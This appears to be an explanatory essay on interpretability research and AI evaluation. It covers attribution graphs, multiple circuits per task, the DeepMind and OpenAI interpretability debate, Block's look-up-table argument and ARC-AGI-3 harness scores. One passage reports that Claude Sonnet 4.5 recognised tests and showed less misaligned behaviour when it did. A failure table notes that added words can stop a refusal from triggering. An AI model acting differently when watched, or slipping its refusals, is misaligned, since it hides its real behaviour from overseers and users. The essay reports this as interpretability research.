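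Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and the lens is equally useful for explaining an answer either way.

### How much is open to report

A model can probably report only a small part of its work. The figure of less than 10% measures variation in the stream rather than work, so we can't get the exact share from it. What the model can report also changes, since a count that it uses silently can become available to report when someone asks for it.

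Intermediate results seem to be the most promising thing to ask about. A model might correctly report that it thought of a spider before it answered 8, because that word was available inside it and affected the answer. Someone would still have to check the report, since the model could have made up a plausible story afterwards. There is much less reason to trust its description of the steps between intermediate results.

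Arithmetic is a particularly hard case. When researchers replaced number words in the J-space, the answer often didn't change as expected. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match their words. Either would make it difficult for Claude to describe how it adds 36 and 59. Researchers could usefully apply the lens to that sum to see whether anything like the rough estimate of 92 appears. If it does, they could try training the model to report it.

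## How complete the explanations are

A complete explanation of an answer would cover every part of the model that affected the answer and would still work on new prompts. The table compares the best-explained cases with that standard.

| Case | Model | Input | Parts named | Predicted new behaviour? | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One layer, 512 neurons | 3 tokens | 5 frequencies, 433 neurons | Only the effects of ablation | How neurons multiply |
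| Closing a string | Sparse, at most tens of millions of nonzero weights | A line of code | 12 nodes, 9 edges | Only the effects of ablation | Other uses of the same parts |
| Closing brackets | Sparse, similar size | Lists of up to about 70 elements | 7 nodes, 4 edges | Yes, mistakes on new prompts | 48 more neurons and 11 attention channels |
| Calendar sums | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion parameters | One question | 28 neurons in one layer | Yes, when researchers patched in a sum | How the sum becomes a month |
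| 36 + 59 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | One sum | Two paths of features | Yes, when researchers swapped a feature | How the model detects that it should add |
| Rabbit couplet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a dozen words | A few groups of features | Yes, when researchers inserted a word | Why later words attend to the line break |

Most of these predictions are about what happens when somebody changes the model's internal state. Only the explanation for brackets predicted mistakes that the unaltered model then made on new prompts.

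Researchers have explained most of the neurons in the modular network, but only a tiny fraction of those in one layer of Llama. The port of Bun and the unit distance proof aren't in the table because nobody has published a trace of the model's internal computation for any step of either.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The explanations of Claude come from attribution graphs, and Anthropic has measured some of what these graphs miss. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) divide what an MLP adds to the residual stream, $y$, into the part that the transcoder's features reproduce, $\hat y$, and an error, $e$:

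$$y=\hat y+e$$

The graph includes $e$ as an "error node" with a fixed value. This makes the graph's output match Claude's exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. An error node has no inputs, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't go any further.

The average error was 21.7% on a normalised scale for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller model with 18 layers. When the team ran the smaller model on features alone, without adding the errors back, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, because the team had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident.

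Errors matter more in long computations. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of every feature's input comes from other features and 20% from errors. You could trace 51% of the influence on an answer back through three steps, but only 11% through ten.

Sometimes the errors hide what researchers are trying to find. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software, using jumbled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. They couldn't trace which parts of the request led to the refusal, because almost all the nodes at the jumbled words were error nodes.

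Even without errors, a graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. A completeness score of 1 would mean that none of the input to the important nodes came from errors or discarded nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and a graph with 27 nodes, few enough for a person to take in, scored 0.58.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given. Claude continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer "B" to the option's label but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits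 in Language Models* describes a way to trace, without a transcoder, what makes an attention head attend where it does, which may help to fill this gap.

Each graph explains one token on one prompt, and it is hard to tell which parts would appear in other graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. The transcoder had split the function of producing that word across many narrower features, which researchers have to group by hand. The team also looked for feature-to-feature connections that apply to every prompt. They could interpret these connections for sums of two numbers below 100, but mostly not elsewhere.

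A graph can be broadly right but miss some details. When the team suppressed Claude's features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made Claude add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. In broader tests, the graphs predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

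Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. When the method works, Lindsey and colleagues usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. If each token took two hours, a 10,000-token proof would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. These figures date from March 2025, and newer tools may be faster.

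### Several circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2 and a standard test to challenge the assumption that a model has one mechanism for each task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John".

One study treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. A training process searched for a small set of connections that could do a given task with all the others set to zero. A second search added a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

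The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. The circuits from 20 searches averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible combinations of connections. Suppose five connections add 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 points to the correct name's lead, and a circuit passes if its lead is at least 5. The connections worth 4 and 1 form a passing circuit. The connection worth 3 and either one worth 2 form another, which shares no connections with the first. With thousands of connections, there are vastly more ways to reach the required lead.

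But the 11 shared connections alone got over 90% of the sentences right, and just three of them got 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good circuits without the three when they tested sentences beginning "Mary and John" separately from those beginning "John and Mary". Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31%.

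The low overlap also depends on the test being lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% under this kind of test. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap rose to 34%.

The circuit with three connections may work very crudely. Its one attention head receives nothing through its queries or keys, so it presumably gives every word equal weight. It could still favour "Mary" if it lowers a name's score each time that name appears, because "John" appears twice. Even if the circuit works this way, it would be a poor description of everything the full model does with the sentence.

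Researchers already knew that models can have backup components. When they ablate the GPT-2 heads that normally supply the name in this task, other heads that had been doing little take over, which is sometimes called the hydra effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes backup paths as OR gates, meaning that either path alone is enough.

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits aren't backups, because they are all active while the model runs normally. Their main test doesn't quite establish this, since it runs each circuit with the rest of the model switched off. The evidence for parallel paths in Claude is better. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contains both the path through Texas and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths for almost every prompt they studied.

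A circuit can outperform the model it is meant to explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested an earlier, well-known circuit for the task on sentences that repeat both names, and the circuit did better than GPT-2. It detects repetition only through the second "John", so a repeated "Mary" can't interfere. The researchers had to add 20 connections to explain how the full model handles three mentions of "Mary".

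Searches may also find the same circuit for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, with one search method, the circuits for any two of six tasks shared most of their components in Google's Gemma-2 models. The circuits for a logic task and for the task with names were identical. With another method, the overlap fell almost to zero at one setting, as the circuits got smaller.

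It is therefore safer to say that researchers have found *a* mechanism for a task than *the* mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury that works in relays, with a new panel each day reading the notes that earlier panels left on a table. If some jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their work. On this view, researchers should ask which mechanisms control a particular output, and whether those mechanisms are sound, instead of looking for the one place where a model understands something.

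The bracket circuit is more likely than most to be the mechanism the full model uses, because it also predicted the model's mistakes, which another circuit that gave the same correct answers might not have done.

### What to aim for

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can test on concrete safety problems in today's models. Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda that July, describes a more modest goal of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques for the rest.

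The essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, found using a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the perfect score was misleading without knowing how the model recognises tests.

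The essay also explains why the team was disappointed with the more ambitious work. Tools such as sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and backup components make ablations hard to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce those errors without knowing how low they had to be for the tools to be useful. The team doesn't rule out full reverse engineering or want all such work to stop, but it thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical tasks.

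About a week later, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals only a little. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can show at once that several of your assumptions were wrong. It also warns that a fix may stop working on a new kind of model if nobody knows why it worked on the old one.

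To show progress, the essay compares OpenAI's sparse circuits with a 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between the two names. The older explanation needed over two dozen attention heads, while the sparse circuits perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. This comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits, as the essay acknowledges. A small circuit is also weak evidence of understanding, because three connections in ordinary GPT-2 can do most of the task with names.

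Gyges worries that some behaviours may have no short explanation, and this could be true of much of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that describing Claude's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay says no one can fully understand a model, because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind.

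One reply is that you could look up only the details needed for a particular question. The commenter answers that you would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes your answer wrong. If an answer that is probably right is enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. The OpenAI researcher admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. The modular network shows that a fairly short explanation can exist, though that network had only one task to learn.

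Basic research can have unplanned practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the example of induction heads, which complete repeated patterns such as "Aunt Sally". Their discovery led to improvements in another type of language model.

The two sides agree more about evidence than about goals. Google DeepMind's team accepts research aimed purely at understanding if it produces a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's prediction about long lists meets that requirement, even though closing brackets has no obvious bearing on safety.

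## What strong output shows about general capacity

Language models have ported a large program, written verse that many readers like, and disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. A natural conclusion is that such a system has a general ability that will carry over to tasks nobody has given it yet. People rely on this conclusion whenever they use a model for something new, since testers can't try every task in advance.

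The argument from strong output to general capacity has two steps. You first conclude from a model's success on some tasks that it has a procedure that works on a wide range of tasks. You then conclude that it will succeed on tasks outside the test. The first step fails if the model succeeded through a shortcut that works only on tasks like those in the test, and the second fails if the model has a general procedure but doesn't use it on the new task.

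Probability theory shows how much a good score supports a general procedure $G$ over a shortcut $S$:

$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{score})}{P(S\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(G)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid G)}{P(\text{score}\mid S)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, and a general procedure would have a 99% chance of getting each one right. The table compares two such tests, using made-up figures for the shortcut and assuming the questions are independent.

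| Questions | Shortcut's accuracy | Chance of 20 out of 20 by shortcut | By general procedure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the training examples | 95% | 36% | 82% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Chosen to defeat the shortcut | 50% | About 1 in a million | 82% | About 860,000 to 1 |

Both models have perfect scores, but only the score on the harder test gives much reason to think a model uses a general procedure, and even that test rules out only the shortcut its designers had in mind.

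### The case for judging by output

We routinely judge people by their output. An examiner gives someone a driving licence after watching them drive for less than an hour, without knowing how their brain works. In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that we should judge AI in the same way, and that current models already have general intelligence.

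They describe three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

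*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the shift from discussing general intelligence to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some definitions of AGI are far more demanding. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model could win an olympiad gold medal and still not meet this definition, because it might need a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a card game.

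The range of tasks a model can do is a better argument for general capacity than any single achievement. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave an early version of GPT-4 tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. They concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

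One of the best-known tests in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) was to write a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof, Euclid's, takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. GPT-4 put this argument into verse.

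Euclid's proof surely appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, but rhymed versions were probably rare, so the model likely combined two skills. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company hasn't published the data. The same report described mistakes in short sums, so the model's broad ability had surprising gaps.

To explain such breadth, Bubeck suggested in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* that as training text becomes more varied, a model has to find more general rules to predict it, until the only thing the texts share is that intelligent beings wrote them. This fits the modular network, which moved from memorised answers to a general method. But a model could also reduce its error by learning thousands of narrow rules, as the neurons in Llama seem to do for sums, so varied data doesn't guarantee one general ability.

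A model's output can also show that it isn't repeating a stored answer. In March 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave ChatGPT a program that calculates the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The model worked out the right result without running any code, but gave a wrong answer when he asked directly for the 83rd Fibonacci number. If it had memorised the number, you would expect it to get both right. Scientific American adds that the ability breaks down when the calculation becomes too complex.

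Open problems in mathematics provide stronger evidence. No text contained the answer to Erdős's conjecture about sets whose sums all differ before Astra disproved it. But Astra failed on 63 of the 68 mathematics problems in that test. Solving an open problem shows that a model can do something new, but not how many other new things it can do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, isn't enough to establish general intelligence. He contrasts that success with AI's modest effect on the economy, citing an estimate that automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Productivity is only indirect evidence of what models can do, because it partly depends on how quickly firms change the way they work. The estimate also dates from 2025, before the strongest results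 in mathematics.

### A machine that answers from a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, contains the classic argument against judging by output. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for a person in typed conversation. Block imagined a machine that would pass this test without thinking.

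Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Suppose programmers write down and store every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. It can do this for the full hour, whatever the judge says.

Block thought that all the intelligence in these answers belonged to the programmers, and that the machine had no more of it than a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on whether it can give sensible ones, because the machine can give sensible replies and isn't intelligent.

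The table would be impossibly large. Even if the judge had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be a trillion possible conversations to store after 12 words, about as many as a very large model has parameters. After 80 words there would be $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. People can type thousands of words in an hour. Block replied to this objection that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

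His reply works for that purpose, but it makes the machine a poor model of any system that exists. A language model that can talk sensibly for an hour must have learned something much shorter than a table. *Against LLM reductionism* disputes claims that what models do is shallow, including the claim that they merely retrieve text from a massive look-up table. The arithmetic supports the paper's argument against the look-up table claim.

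What the model found may not be general, because a small table of answers can be enough to pass a small test. Early in its training, the modular network could answer the sums it had memorised and few others, so on those sums it worked like Block's machine. But a table can also be part of a sound method. Claude seems to combine stored sums of last digits with a rough estimate of the total, which lets it add pairs of numbers it may never have seen. To know how far a model's ability extends, you have to know what it stores and how it uses that information.

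### Bad answers from good procedures

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired pianist may play a piece badly without having forgotten it. A model's performance can make it seem either more or less competent than it is.

A model can perform well with a poor method. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using data in which some actors' names appeared mostly in reviews of one kind. The model classified reviews reliably, but attention heads pushed it towards a verdict based on the actor's name before it had processed the whole review. Replacing the name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the answer. Similarly, a model that closes brackets by taking an average does well until the list gets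 long.

A model can also have a sound procedure and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, often adds correctly and then names the wrong month. Queloz and Beckmann sort such failures into four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The procedure stays inactive | A few words added to a dangerous request can stop a model from activating the mechanism that would refuse it |
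| The model applies it to the wrong situation | A model of taxi routes has an accurate map but loses its own place on it |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it | A model judges an argument invalid because its premises sound absurd |
| There is too little room to compute | A model has to answer at once, when it could have succeeded by writing out the steps |

The taxi model shows how testers can draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer on the turns taxis made in Manhattan. Its next turn was almost always legal, but its routes sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers forced the model to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time, it did much worse. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

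Beckmann and Queloz, working with a colleague, then looked inside the model and report that it contained an accurate map. On long trips and detours, however, it represented its position too weakly, so noise could make it act as if it were at another intersection. If this is right, the model had learned the streets but could still go wrong because it couldn't reliably keep track of where it was. Their analysis was still awaiting publication in September 2026.

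A model can learn a task and still score badly on it if its mechanisms interfere with each other. Rai and colleagues tested models on balancing parentheses and found that unreliable mechanisms were outweighing reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% in some cases.

The same may be true of reasoning in general. A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to reason at length. Venhoff and colleagues found internal signatures of planning, checking and backtracking in such a model. They trained a simple classifier to choose which of these should come next and adjusted the model's activations accordingly. This closed most of the gap between the base model and a fully trained reasoning model. The base model apparently had most of the skills but used them at the wrong times.

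Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) connect these problems in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They warn against treating every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, since something unrelated may have got in the way, and against dismissing a successful method just because people don't use it. For example, Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 is sound and gets the right answer, but it would fail a school marking scheme that gives points for carrying.

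With people, one ability is usually a reliable sign of related ones, which is partly why short exams work. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that alternate lines must rhyme. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

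Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann think the term goes too far, because the model really could explain the scheme and spot the mistake. They have a point, but the example weakens the argument that strong output shows general capacity. A teacher who heard a pupil give both answers correctly would expect the pupil to complete the poem correctly, but the same expectation of a model needs separate evidence.

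### When a doctor needs to know

Queloz and Beckmann use these cases to propose a new account of what it means for a model to understand something. They reject three common positions:

- **Anthropomorphisers** apply the word "understanding" to models just as they would to people.
- **Deflationists** say models never understand anything and that only mathematical or statistical descriptions are appropriate.
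- **Indifferentists** think the question is idle as long as the answers are good.

They answer the last two with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model suggests an unusual diagnosis, and she has to decide whether to trust it. She doesn't yet know whether the diagnosis is good, so she can't ignore how the model reached it.

A mathematical description of a model won't help someone judge the model's diagnosis, because it would be equally true whether the diagnosis was accurate or ludicrous. Someone who calls the model's work pattern-matching still has to separate patterns that reflect the causes of disease from superficial ones.

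A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis might look at its test scores, but a model can score 95% by using shortcuts, and her patient may be among the other 5%. Its results on similar patients would be more useful, but to know which patients are similar, she would have to know what disease this one has, which is what she is asking the model. So she needs to know about something inside the model that stays the same from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann argue that, whatever words she uses, she will be drawing the distinction that people normally draw with the word "understanding".

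A deflationist could accept all of this and say that the doctor only needs to know whether the model's method is reliable. The remaining disagreement would be about a word, and the doctor would face the same problem whichever word was used.

The argument for understanding a model's inner workings is strongest where nobody can check its answers independently. If a model produces a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, mathematicians can trust the theorem without any view about what the model understands. People who consider the inner workings irrelevant are therefore right about that proof, and partly right about code with strict tests. But Lean's acceptance of one proof doesn't show whether the model will solve the next problem. Predicting that requires knowing something about the model itself.

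### Sound circuitry

In Queloz and Beckmann's account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from what they call sound circuitry. Roughly, this means internal parts that correspond to the things that matter in the subject, connected in a way that makes use of how those things depend on one another. The account sets four conditions:

1. The sound circuitry exists somewhere in the model.
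2. The case at hand activates it.
3. The model applies it correctly to that case.
4. It controls the output, so that less reliable mechanisms don't override it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom to check for, and its most likely answer was visual disturbances.

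The attribution graph shows that the symptoms in the prompt activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these activated features for its other symptoms. Claude could have produced the same answer without this step, just by associating the words in the prompt with the words in the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which would fit the rival diagnosis. This is decent evidence that the preeclampsia diagnosis controlled the answer, although it justifies trust only in cases very much like this one.

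Queloz and Beckmann distinguish depth, which is how accurate and general a model's circuitry is, from hold, which is how reliably the model uses it. An ordinary test score doesn't separate the two. A shallow rule that the model always follows and an excellent one that it often fails to use can give the same patchy results, but they need different fixes. A model with no good procedure needs more basic training, while one that has a good procedure but doesn't use it may only need further training or more time to think.

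A model can have several circuits for one task, so the account doesn't require it to use the same one every time. If a sound circuit is inactive on some occasion, researchers can't conclude that the model is guessing, because another sound circuit may be doing the task. The account also allows a sound method to be made of crude parts, as when Claude adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with the last digit.

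### The problem with frontier models

Nobody can yet apply these conditions to the models and tasks people most want to know about. The examples involve small networks, single sums and one short medical prompt, which are much simpler cases than porting a program or choosing an approach to an open problem. Doctors also have no practical way to get an attribution graph before each diagnosis.

Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge the difficulty and give several replies. Some small transformers have learned sound circuitry, so larger ones should be able to as well. There is also reason to think size helps models generalise, because larger networks seem to get stuck less often during training and have room for procedures suited to rare tasks, which smaller models have to neglect.

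These points make sound circuitry in large models more plausible, but they can't show that a given model has it for a given task, let alone that the model used it to produce a particular output. Queloz and Beckmann themselves note that bigger models also have more room for memorised answers.

They also reply that researchers often don't need to reconstruct a whole model, since they can study one kind of task at a time. Developers already include some internal evidence in the reports they publish with new models. Where there is none, researchers can get hints from a model's behaviour by testing it on unfamiliar cases, rewording questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and changing details that should. For the pregnant patient, moving her blood pressure from the start of the description to the end shouldn't change the answer, but lowering it to normal probably should.

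This advice is sensible, but it means that the new account still relies mostly on testing output for large models. The account does make it clearer what to test for. A good score is stronger evidence of general capacity when the questions could have exposed a shortcut, as in the harder test at the start of this section.

Research mathematics raises a further problem. Researchers can check a circuit for addition against what they know about numbers, and the preeclampsia features against a medical textbook. But when a model selects number fields as deserving "a closer look" in an unsolved problem, nobody knows what a sound procedure for making that choice would look like. Researchers might trace the circuit perfectly and still have to judge whether it deserves trust by seeing how often its choices work out.

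### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

If we have to judge models by their behaviour, we need good tests of it, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the most careful attempts to test how models deal with something new. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

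The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a reference player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The score is the square of the person's action count divided by the model's, so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring discourages models from trying everything until something works. Later levels count for more.

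Different patterns of play can therefore produce the same total score. If all levels counted equally, a model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%. So would a model that matched the person on 63% of levels and failed completely on the rest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the second pattern is closer to the truth. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

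In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

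| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's performance more than any change in the reasoning setting. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $18,800 for the best run, compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness.

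The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the two results became mixed up. News reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much higher than Sol's result.

Sol's low score had already puzzled OpenAI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company points out that Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old text, Sol scored 38.3%, nearly five times the official 7.8%. (OpenAI's "tripled" presumably refers to a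 different starting score.) The official score therefore partly measured how well Sol could play without its earlier reasoning.

Some kinds of help from a model's software make a high score meaningless. At the test's launch, researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had evidently done much of the work, rather as Block's programmers had. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings open to every customer. OpenAI's adapter is a general setting of this kind.

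Astra's 99.9% score shows that it can work out nearly all of these games when it keeps its reasoning, and it would be odd to deny it that ability because it does worse without that reasoning. Its 62.7% on the Standard harness shows that it is less good at deciding what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed on that harness too, and uses the Standard score to compare models. A buyer who will use OpenAI's features anyway may care more about the 99.9%.

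ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied how two models played the games by reviewing 160 recordings and the written reasoning that accompanied each action. Both models had scored under 0.5%. Astra's notes were unusually precise. It invented a compact notation for a game's objects, the rules and the moves it planned. This suggests that Astra builds a working model of each game, but the notes are also output, and they don't show how it found the rules.

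ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model is AGI, and after Astra's result it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. Developers can also practise on the public games, so success on the hidden ones shows that a model can handle new games of a familiar type.

Astra improved less on other tests. It scored 61 on a broad index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and it got worse at some tasks, including scientific programming in Python. The firm released a harder version of the index a day later, so the old one may not have separated strong models well. Still, The Next Web calls Astra's gains real but narrow. If one general ability produced all these scores, you would expect such a large gain in one area to come with clearer gains in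 others.

Even the order of the models changes from test to test. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was still seventh overall in late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). No OpenAI model was in the top ten, although the company had by then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3. Arena measures which answers people like, so its ranking doesn't contradict that score. But the two results make it harder to place these systems on a single line from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* finds that much of the talk about AGI and intelligence explosions assumes such a line.
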